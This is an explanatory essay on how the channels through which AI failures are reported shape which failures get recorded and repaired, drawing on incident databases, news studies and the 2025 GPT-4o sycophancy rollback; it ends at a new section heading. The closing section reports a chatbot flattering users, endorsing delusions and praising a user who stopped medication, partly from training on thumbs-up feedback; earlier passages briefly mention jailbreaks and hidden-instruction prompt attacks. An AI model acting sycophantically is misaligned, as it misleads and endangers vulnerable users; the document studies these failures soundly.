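# How the channel through which AI failures are reported affects which ones get fixed

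## How AI failures reach the people who can fix them

An AI failure occurs when an AI system harms someone or behaves in a way its developers did not intend. For example, a chatbot may recommend a dangerous dose of medicine, or a hiring tool may reject good applicants because of where they live. Developers test their systems before release, but they cannot foresee every use. Many failures first appear after the public starts using the product, and developers can fix only the failures they learn about.

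A reporting channel is the route by which news of an AI failure gets from the person who encountered it to someone who can act on it. Every channel misses some failures and is more likely to miss some than others, so the failures a company knows about are a skewed sample of those that occurred. Statisticians call this selection bias. Whether it also changes which failures companies fix is a separate and harder question.

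### Four channels

Public outcry is the most visible channel. Users post screenshots and journalists write stories when something strikes them as shocking, unjust or funny. These reports aren't addressed to the developer, whose staff read them along with everyone else. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that social media brings up problems "amenable to virality". A flaw that affects a small share of users, or that makes for a dull post, is much less likely to come up this way.

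A private report goes straight to the company. The sender may be an annoyed customer pressing a thumbs-down button or a researcher writing to a safety team, and usually wants the failure fixed. But some products give users no way to report one. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 products with generative AI features, most of them popular, and found that 8 had no mechanism for user feedback.

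When the law requires a report, the company usually already knows of the failure and must tell a public authority, which can then press for a repair. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act gives companies 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). An amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July 2026 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force"). California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

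Bug bounty programs pay outsiders for reporting flaws that fall within published rules. The participants are mainly security researchers, who work for money and professional standing. They send their findings to the company's security team, often through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and noted that Google defines four categories of prompt attack (manipulating a model through the text it reads) but accepts only three under its program's rules.

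Automated monitoring needs no human reporter. Software, often another AI model, scans how a system is used and alerts the company's staff. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers: quick filters that check inputs and outputs as the model runs, slower classifiers that re-examine what the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so a high count may be a sign of good monitoring rather than of a worse product.

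One failure can pass through several channels and sometimes ends up in an unsuitable one. Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers had trouble working out where to send a report. They see this as one reason so many jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse) appear on social media.

### Flaws, hazards, incidents and vulnerabilities

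The channels accept different kinds of reports, and the terms they use for them are easy to confuse. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot sometimes recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller late in a long conversation. That tendency is a flaw, meaning a condition or behavior of the system that allows an unsafe or otherwise unwanted result, whether or not anyone has been harmed. A safety engineer would call it a hazard, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. An incident is an actual event, such as a customer taking the double dose and falling ill.

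If an outsider can make the chatbot give the wrong dose at will by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, the flaw is also a vulnerability, the security profession's word for a flaw that someone could exploit. Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" almost identically and distinguish them mainly by which profession uses each term.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. If a pharmacist catches the error in time, the AI Incident Database, a public catalog built mostly from news reports, would still count the event because its definition includes "near harm". The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not cover near misses. It may also be hard to find a place to report the pharmacy's bad advice before anyone falls ill. Longpre and colleagues compared reporting forms, including those of the bounty programs at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.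 Those programs took reports of vulnerabilities, and the double dose hardly qualifies as one because no attacker was involved.

### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The description also fits the other channels if a developer, a regulator or a bounty program replaces the database at the end of the funnel.

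First, someone or something has to notice the harm. Users can spot an offensive picture at a glance, but a bias that shows only across many pictures is harder to notice because most users see only their own. In the *WeAudit* (2025) user study, people examining image generators often found harms they had previously overlooked when they compared one group of outputs with another.

Attribution means recognizing the harm as an AI failure. A rejected loan applicant may not know that a model scored the application. Even people who suspect an algorithm can hesitate. Dai and colleagues cite earlier research in which participants were unsure whether a behavior was harmful when they did not know how others had experienced it.

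Somebody must then record the failure, and the record must survive. This is harder when a system acts over many steps. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of AI agents may not keep enough information for an investigator to trace what happened, and that logging more of what users type raises privacy concerns.

To pass the disclosure filter, the record has to reach someone who will report it. The evidence about the obstacles to this is comparatively good. The multiple-choice feedback forms that Frik and colleagues examined always offered categories for output quality, such as relevance or accuracy, but only sometimes for harm, bias or offensive content. The researchers infer that some of these concerns may go under-reported, though they did not count the missing reports. Some of the 13 eBay users they interviewed doubted that product teams would read feedback or fix anything.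 Fear of exposure also discourages reporting. Only 3 of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed let reporters stay anonymous. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that companies' worry about exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. Its counterexample is European aviation, where the rules combine a duty to report with non-punitive treatment and the removal of identifying details.

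Capture happens when the intended recipient picks up the report. For a news-based database, this means an editor or a program finds the article. For a developer, it may mean a support agent forwards a complaint to the engineers instead of closing the ticket. The scope filter then removes any report that falls outside the recipient's definitions, however serious the failure.

Mengesha and colleagues describe two ends of the range of inclusion probability, the chance that a failure ends up on record. The probability is high when a chatbot in the United States produces a shocking output, the output goes viral and the company issues a statement. It is low when a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalizes residents of certain postcodes, no claimant can afford to pursue the case and no journalist writes about it. The lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having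 identified the pattern. Both examples are illustrations, and the paper gives no measured rates for them.

### Why the losses multiply

The biases at the various stages, they write, "compound multiplicatively". The reason is that each filter works only on what the previous one let through. If people detect half of all occurrences and attribute half of those to AI, a quarter remain. For all six filters:

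expected reports = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

N is the number of times the failure occurred. The first pass rate, p₁, is the share of occurrences that somebody detects, p₂ is the share of detected occurrences that somebody attributes to AI, and so on through the last filter, scope. Because each rate is a share of what passed the previous stage, the formula holds even if the filters are not independent. The product of the six rates is the inclusion probability.

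Epidemiologists have measured chains of this kind. In *Nontyphoidal Salmonella Infection, Guangdong Province, China, 2012*, 38.6 percent of people with diarrhea sought medical care, and hospitals took samples in 45.3 percent of the cases they registered and tested 29.9 percent of those samples. Together, these rates mean that about 5 cases in 100 reached a laboratory test. Care-seeking and sampling rates also rise with severity. The American study *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* used rates of 35 and 36 percent for bloody diarrhea, compared with 18 and 19 percent for milder illness. Because both rates are about twice as high for bloody diarrhea, a severe case is nearly four times as likely to yield a sample.

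No one has comparable rates for AI failures, so this example is invented. An image generator produces an offensive picture 1,000 times, and a chatbot gives wrong advice 100,000 times about which welfare benefits people can claim.

| Filter | Offensive image: pass rate | Cases left | Wrong benefits advice: pass rate | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | – | 1,000 | – | 100,000 |
| Detection | 0.5 | 500 | 0.05 | 5,000 |
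| Attribution | 0.8 | 400 | 0.1 | 500 |
| Recording | 0.5 | 200 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Disclosure | 0.05 | 10 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Capture | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Scope | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The developer receives ten reports of the picture and one of the advice. The advice was a hundred times as common but appears a tenth as common, a distortion by a factor of 1,000. It builds up over several stages, none of which contributes more than a factor of ten. In this example, the developer could not correct the distortion by widening its rules or reading its mail more carefully, because the capture and scope stages already let everything through.

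Even if 100,000 errors are expected to produce one report of the wrong advice, there is about a 37 percent chance that none arrives, assuming reports are independent. Real reports are less independent because one viral post can prompt hundreds of others, which tends to widen the gap in favor of the picture. A single good report may be all an engineer needs to find a flaw, but one complaint about benefits advice looks like an isolated case.

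Changes in the number of reports over time are similarly hard to interpret. The number of harms, N, depends on exposure (the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred) and on how often the system fails per use. Reports may therefore increase because the system has become more dangerous, because people use it more, or because the public is paying more attention. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these causes, for instance in their estimate for chatbot conversations about self-harm.

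### Being reported and being repaired

After a failure is reported, a second selection occurs when the recipient decides what to do about it. The chance that a failure is repaired through a given channel is the chance that it is reported there (its inclusion probability) multiplied by the chance that it is repaired once reported. The chance of repair after a report can be low even when the chance of a report is high. A few of the AI companion users interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) said they had tried to report harmful experiences to the platforms and were deflected, blamed or ignored.

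Most recipients first triage reports, sorting them by urgency and deciding which to act on. *Wayback Machine* (2020), a study of bug reports in three open-source software projects, found that the bugs developers fixed almost always had higher average priority and severity than those they left open. Triage should work this way if the ratings are right, but they depend partly on what the report contains. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, the product through which the person used it and the location, whereas most forms collect only the model's name. Recipients also stressed that it is important to know whether the reporter has gone public or is about to. Publicity can thus affect the priority of a report, even one submitted privately.

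Embarrassment probably works in the same way, though the evidence is mostly about what companies say. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found 48 with a report that editors had tagged as a response. Most of the tagged reports were reactions from victims, legislators and others, or company remarks prompted by journalists or regulators. Only five were official, unprompted statements from a developer or deployer. Those came in cases that were hard to deny, and they promised improvement without explaining what would change. The data cover statements rather than repairs, so they would miss a company that fixed a problem without announcing it.

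Legal risk may also prompt companies to act. Richards and colleagues looked at seven incidents that drew a response and in which users were harmed by a system that one company had both built and deployed. In three of them, authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data law. In most of the others, the response was limited, such as an acknowledgment or the temporary removal of a feature. Seven cases are too few to be strong evidence.

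How quickly a failure gets fixed also depends on how hard it is to fix. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, about a week after complaints began to spread, and it only had to restore the earlier version. Reddit posts about people sliding into delusions over weeks of conversation with the chatbot did not lead to such a quick fix. Dai and colleagues think the obvious reason is that the problem was more complex. They also suspect that individual stories on Reddit put less pressure on the company than a mass of similar posts on Twitter, which would make the channel a second cause. We can't tell from these two cases how much each cause contributed.

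A recipient can also answer every report without fixing the underlying flaw. Dai and colleagues compare two American reporting systems outside AI. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks, which must respond to each one, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation prompted by patterns in the complaints. Administrators of the national system for reporting vaccine side effects look for unusually frequent combinations of vaccine and symptom, and have found clinically relevant side effects that way. A developer that treats the one complaint about benefits advice only as a matter of placating a customer is handling it as the first system would.

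The most direct evidence that the reporting channel affects repairs comes from Microsoft's cloud services for generative AI. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that between June 2020 and February 2024, engineers dealt with failures faster when a monitor had raised the alarm than when a person had. The monitors' alerts often included diagnostic details and a link to a troubleshooting guide, which a customer's complaint would lack. But the two channels also brought in different kinds of failures. Users were often the ones to report invalid outputs, which can have many causes, from faulty hardware to a customer's own misuse. Some of the delay may therefore be due to the kind of failure rather than how it was reported.

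## What incident databases built from news record and miss

Few companies publish internal incident records like Microsoft's, so researchers studying AI failures turn to public databases. They most often cite the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. All three draw mainly on the news, so a failure is usually recorded only if a journalist reports it and an editor or a piece of software then classifies it as an incident.

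### How the three databases collect incidents

The AIID relies on people who send in articles. By spring 2026 it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. An unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934. Most contributors happen to come across an article about an incident and submit it, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation tools to search foreign news. Editors then review the submissions and group reports on the same event under one incident.

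Because the AIID has so few contributors, what they happen to read affects which incidents it records. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers 109 entries added between February and April 2026, including older incidents that the database had missed, especially ones from non-English media. Someone had written about them at the time, but they entered the AIID only after Atherton and others searched for them.

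The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) describes a database built from news, without contributors. A service called Event Registry scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". AIM takes in about 1,000 events a day with tags such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car". A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (it plausibly could) and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common label among an event's articles becomes the event's label. Finally, a model compares the event's summary with the ten most similar ones already in AIM to determine whether any of them belong together.

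By spring 2026 this process had produced 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, but these are not all distinct events. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, which is meant to catch the peak of coverage, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably appear as a separate event. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, a regulator opens an investigation three weeks later and the family sues the following year, AIM could count that crash three times. A crash covered for only two days would count once, so the window gives extra weight to the cases that already get the most attention.

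Duplicates and articles about general patterns can make a database's entry count much higher than the number of individual cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm or had failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

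People review the entries in both the AIAAIC Repository and the AIID. The AIAAIC's definition of an incident, quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), begins with "a sudden known or unknown event". A harm that builds up over years does not easily fit that definition.

Researchers often pool the databases. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (*Whose Risks Count?*, 2026) screened AIM's entries for actual harm, merged duplicates across all three sources and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The two databases with human editors accounted for 2,872 of them, and the other 6,129 came from AIM alone. Any pooled count therefore depends heavily on how AIM's software processes news articles. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, another common source, takes its incidents from the AIID and classifies them by type of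 risk and severity of harm, so it also lacks any incident the AIID misses.

### Harms that are hard to file as events

Mengesha and colleagues believe that news-based databases over-represent acute, dramatic and novel harms to individual consumers, especially when AI's role is obvious and the victim is vocal, English-speaking and well resourced. They expect the databases to miss slow, diffuse harms that are hard to attribute to AI, especially those that affect marginalized or remote communities. They place bias cases that end up in court, harms found by academic surveys and terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet between these two extremes. This ranking is their judgment, not a measurement, though the older incidents found in non-English media are consistent with it.

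The difficulty of recording slow harms is better documented, because editors run into it in their work. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Families were wrongly accused of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The incident has no clear start, because nobody is sure when the algorithm began to affect decisions. It has no clear end either, since many children went into foster care and the harm to their families continued. An editor also has to choose between one entry for the whole scandal and one for every family.

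An AI system can also repeat the same failure many times. A translation program may make the same sexist error for a great many people, and a chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands even if it rarely makes things up. The AIID's editors have proposed filing such repeats as "variants" of a known incident. This keeps the database manageable but makes the number of incidents a poor guide to the number of people harmed, since a single entry may cover one car crash or hundreds of wrong answers.

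Some harms are visible only in aggregate. A recommendation algorithm might amplify misinformation across a whole country without noticeably affecting any one user. Paeth and colleagues accept such cases into the AIID but find them the hardest to analyze or compare with others. Li and colleagues expect few of these harms to surface at all, and give as examples the loss of human creativity and damage to the climate, which researchers can measure only over months or years. A single incident can hint at a harm of this kind, as when an image generator copies an artist's work, but the entry will describe the copying and not the decline of the profession.

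These limits affect the conclusions researchers draw from the databases. Li and colleagues coded 499 generative AI incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC by hand, leaving out AIM because software curates it and its definition of an incident is broader. They found that most incidents arose from the way people used the systems and that most harmed someone other than the user. Both findings may be true of generative AI in general, or they may reflect which incidents reach the news. The victim of a faked nude photograph knows about it and can often name a culprit, while a person whom a chatbot has slowly misled may have nothing to tell a reporter. Li and colleagues say that their sample probably does not represent the scope or frequency of real harms. They also assumed the worst case when a report left it unclear whether anyone had been hurt. For instance, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have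 a dog put down, they coded the decision as a mistake.

### What journalists cover

Newsrooms make the first selection of which AI failures reach these databases. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on English-language articles about AI that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model picked out 12,385 articles that described negative effects of AI and sorted the effects into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog of risks named in dozens of academic, government and industry frameworks. For each of three categories, the table gives the percentage of each country's articles that reported it. An article could count toward more than one category.

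| Country of outlet | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 |

The differences between countries were statistically significant for all seven categories except privacy and security. The category for overreliance on AI and loss of human agency got the least coverage overall, at 9.3 percent of articles.

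Coverage also varied with outlets' political leaning. Allaham and colleagues grouped 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets using ratings from Media Bias Fact Check, a website that assesses the leanings of news sources. Right-leaning outlets reported discrimination or toxic content in 36.1 percent of their articles, compared with 24.9 percent for left-leaning outlets. They reported socioeconomic or environmental harm in 25.7 percent, compared with 36.7 percent for left-leaning outlets. The two groups often covered different kinds of incidents within the same category. Right-leaning outlets wrote about Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of color, while left-leaning ones wrote about mortgage algorithms that disadvantaged applicants of color and a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error.

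This study compares news coverage across countries but has no independent measure of how often the harms occur, so it can't show whether Indian newspapers neglect discrimination by AI or South African ones dwell on job losses. Because of broken links and paywalls, the researchers could also retrieve only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles on their list. Still, the study is good evidence that a failure's chance of making the news depends on where it happens and who the readers are.

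What counts as news also changes over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) grouped AIM's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracked each theme's share of the coverage. Some themes gained share, some came and went, and some declined. A theme's share can fall even when the number of reports about it rises, as would happen to privacy if stories about it grew by half while stories about deepfakes tripled.

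TIME described changes of this kind in incidents that an AI tool had sorted by type of risk. Reports of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. A developer who assumed that incidents had changed as much as reports might move staff from work on bias to work on fraud. That would be sensible if discrimination had become rarer, but reports of it may have fallen because editors thought they had run enough stories about it.

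### What developers and researchers expect

Comparing a news-based record with lists drawn up by other people can reveal gaps in it. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares three lists. The first comes from model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model card is a document in which developers describe a model and, ideally, its risks. Of 461,181 cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, from which a language model extracted 37,401 mentions of specific risks. The second list is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which then contained 967 risks from 43 frameworks. The third is the AIID, which had 869 incidents as of January 2025. The table shows the percentage of each list that fell into five of the seven categories.

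| Risk category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| Misinformation | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Privacy and security | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 0.6 | 7 | 2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2 | 18 | 4 |

Developers wrote mostly about two categories. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44 percent of their mentions, compared with 27 percent of incidents in the AI Incident Database, and technical failures and limitations made up 37 percent, compared with 24 percent.

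Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have a blind spot for malicious use. Where researchers expect more harm than the AIID contains, as with socioeconomic effects, Rao and colleagues don't conclude that the fears are exaggerated, arguing instead that systemic harms take longer to appear and are less likely to make the news. Both readings are plausible, but the first treats the database as a fair picture of the world and the second treats it as distorted. News-based databases pick up deepfake scams well, so news coverage may account for some of the 22 percent.

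The other two lists are also distorted. Of the cards' risk sections, 96 percent were exact copies of another card's, and the comparison counted the copies. The researchers' list shows how often frameworks name a risk, not the likelihood they assign to it. None of the three lists is accurate enough to be the standard for checking the others.

The two studies suggest that many socioeconomic harms reach the news but not the AIID. Between 25 and 45 percent of the articles in the six-country study reported such harms, but these harms made up only 4 percent of the AIID's incidents. The gap looks bigger than it is, because an article could fall into several categories and many articles described effects that people only feared. But journalists clearly do cover the subject, and much of the loss seems to happen later, at the capture or scope filter, when someone who has to log a specific event reads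 an article about a trend such as falling wages for illustrators.

### Incidents involving children

The largest study of a single group of victims also has difficulty capturing slow harms. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 public incidents in which AI had plausibly harmed someone under 18 or put them at credible risk. Of these, 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID.

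The most common harms to individual children concerned how AI had depicted them or affected their dignity and social identity (475 incidents), followed by psychological harm (409), loss of autonomy (135) and physical harm (85). Sexualized depictions and sexual exploitation together accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total. The researchers also gave each incident one primary cause: how people had deployed, designed or governed the system (779), misuse (297), the model's technical behavior (196) or the handling of private data (59). They call the results on causes provisional because their coders' agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.8 that researchers usually want for firm conclusions.

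Jiao and colleagues warn against treating the ranking as a measure of which harms are most common in the world. Emotional dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional problems develop in private and seldom produce an event that a journalist could report, so the databases probably undercount them. This is an inference from how reporting works, because the study had no second source to check against. But the most frequent type of psychological harm in the study was addiction or compulsive use, with 79 incidents, even though addiction also develops gradually. Perhaps a slow harm can enter the record once a lawsuit or an official investigation gives journalists a specific event to report.

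The data include no accounts from children themselves. Every incident came to light through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator, a platform or some other third party. An adult usually has to notice the harm and think it worth pursuing, which is much easier when a fake nude is circulating at school than when a teenager is privately attached to a chatbot.

The study did not code where the incidents happened or which channel exposed them. The second omission is a pity, because that data could have shown whether lawsuits expose different harms from journalism. Jiao and colleagues recommend that future versions record the channel.

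### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

All of the databases are growing. The AIID went from 869 incidents in January 2025 to 1,200 in October, a figure from *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), and to 1,460 by the following spring. Growing use or attention could explain this as well as growing danger, because the count depends on all three:

recorded incidents = exposure × harms per use × inclusion probability

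The number of recorded harms from a chatbot can rise even as the chatbot becomes safer. If twice as many people use it, an update makes each conversation a quarter less likely to cause harm, and growing interest among reporters makes each harm twice as likely to be recorded, the count triples (2 × 0.75 × 2 = 3). Something like this may have happened with conversations about self-harm. The number of AIID entries that Mengesha and colleagues matched to their question rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. They estimate that use of chatbots for such conversations roughly tripled over the same period, while the share that went badly fell by almost half.

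Attention is the hardest of the three to measure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a term, to distinguish publicity from a real increase in danger. It also models the delay between an event and its report, which can run from days to months. Search data can mislead because a dangerous product also prompts more searches, so a model that attributes every spike to publicity would underestimate the danger.

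The OECD has tried a simpler correction, dividing the number of incidents in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) by the number of all AI-related events in the news. OECD (2026) researchers reported in a conference talk that the number of incidents was increasing while this ratio stayed stable. According to AIM's website, however, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The ratio adjusts for the general rise in interest in AI, but the number of news stories doesn't measure how much AI is used. A wave of articles about AI companies' share prices would lower the ratio even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

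Changes in the databases themselves also make trends harder to interpret. AIM classified news with older machine-learning methods until November 2024, when the OECD switched to language models. The OECD has been reclassifying the earlier entries since then, so a jump in recorded incidents around that date may come from the change in software. In the AIID, a few months of searching foreign newspapers can have a similar effect.

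### What a biased record is still good for

Mengesha and colleagues, who list most of these defects, still defend the databases. They argue mainly that under-reporting is so widespread that the recorded harm is a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm, even in a database that counts some incidents twice. If ten people have verifiably suffered a certain injury, the true number is at least ten, however skewed the sample. This argument holds only after some cleaning of the data. The AIID accepts alleged harms, some of which may not have happened. The 77 AIM entries on self-harm came from three individual cases, so the number of entries would have been a very bad lower bound.

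A lower bound can also be too low to be much use. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots responded badly in millions of conversations about self-harm in 2025, and a handful of individual cases does little to narrow that estimate. They acknowledge that at current levels of reporting the bound typically has a limited effect on their results. Lower bounds also don't show which harms are more common. Even if the databases contain 300 cases of one harm and 20 of another, the second may be more common.

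Incident reports are useful because they include details that a count leaves out, some of which matter for repairs. Jiao and colleagues describe a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, after which armed police came and handcuffed the student. A developer who saw only an error rate would have tried to improve the detector. The report shows that no one had to confirm the alarm before the police responded, which the school could fix without changing the model. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, students used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. The girls had never used the app, so no age check or warning aimed at them could have protected them. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the safeguard has to be in the image generator. One well-described case is enough to support that sort of conclusion, and it doesn't matter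 much whether the case is typical.

The databases contain much less information about whether anyone carried out the repair. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies the responses to incidents in all three databases, points out that lawsuits, regulatory orders, settlements and public statements tend to make the news, whereas a company's internal patches do not. Companies rarely supply the missing information themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that US-listed companies must make to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that the company involved had reported the incident in only 33 cases.

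Most of the repairs that appear in public sources followed outside pressure. Allmendinger and colleagues mention Cruise, which recalled the software of all 950 of its self-driving cars after an accident in October 2023, and Meta, which shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. They attribute these changes to regulators, courts or the press. But repairs made under such pressure are also the most likely to become public, so these examples don't show how often companies fix things without it.

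## Chatbot failures repaired after public outcry

Most of the well-documented repairs made under public pressure were to chatbots. For several failures since 2024, the public record includes the dates of the complaints and the repair, some evidence of earlier warnings, and tests that outsiders ran afterward.

An early case is AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google began placing above US search results in May 2024. Within days people were posting screenshots in which the feature recommended using glue to keep cheese on a pizza and eating a small serving of rocks every day. On May 30 Google's head of search, Liz Reid, announced more than a dozen changes, including limits on the use of satire and forum posts as sources. In June The Verge found the feature suggesting glue again, this time based on news stories about the original mistake.

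### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The best-documented case is GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT in spring 2025. An update that April made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted late on April 29 according to VentureBeat (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It published a more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

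The later account explains how the feedback was used in training. In one stage of training, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

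The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Automated evaluations generally looked good, though none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. Users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before release said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the update.

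*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a less flattering account than OpenAI's. Four employees said that A/B testers preferred the candidate version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's account says that hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. If the employees are right, staff had correctly identified the problem through an internal channel before release, but the company didn't give it enough priority. In both accounts, the company received a private warning but gave more weight to good ratings.

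OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and users complained at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected more alarming examples, including praise for a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. Willison (2025) published a comparison of the two prompts, which shows that the old one included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The repair was complete within five days of the update's release, less than the week that Dai and colleagues allow for it.

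The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are also a reporting channel, and they bring in far more reports than screenshots do. They work well when users can tell that an answer is bad. But someone whom a chatbot has flattered into quitting a job will probably press thumbs-up, so the harm fails at the detection filter and the developer receives positive feedback. OpenAI used this kind of feedback both to train the update and to evaluate it in the A/B test, which made the error harder to catch. The people who complained online weren't representative of users either, but they were judging something the buttons didn't measure.

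After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It allowed for a metaphorical sense but said no evidence supported the literal one. That was only one question, and the version OpenAI had restored is less reassuring. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was a late-March update called GG, and CEO Sam Altman himself wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back any further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore went back to using GG, the second-worst version, after the outcry had removed the worst.

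Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities before leaving the company, asked on May 8 in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) what the right tests would have shown. That month, after the rollback, Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a conversation with ChatGPT that convinced him the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. He broke free of that belief with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, Fortune (2025) reported. Adler later ran the transcript through classifiers, programs that label text, which OpenAI had developed with MIT and released to the public. They marked more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent as affirming that the user was unique, according to Futurism.

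Adler picked this transcript because the conversation had gone badly, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. They do show that after the repair, ChatGPT could still agree with a user almost constantly for weeks, and that OpenAI had a tool that could have detected this.

OpenAI also promised to test new models for sycophancy, let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and in some cases invite volunteers to try a model early. These changes might prevent a repeat and could be more valuable than the rollback, but they are much harder for outsiders to check. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

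### Delusion and self-harm in long conversations

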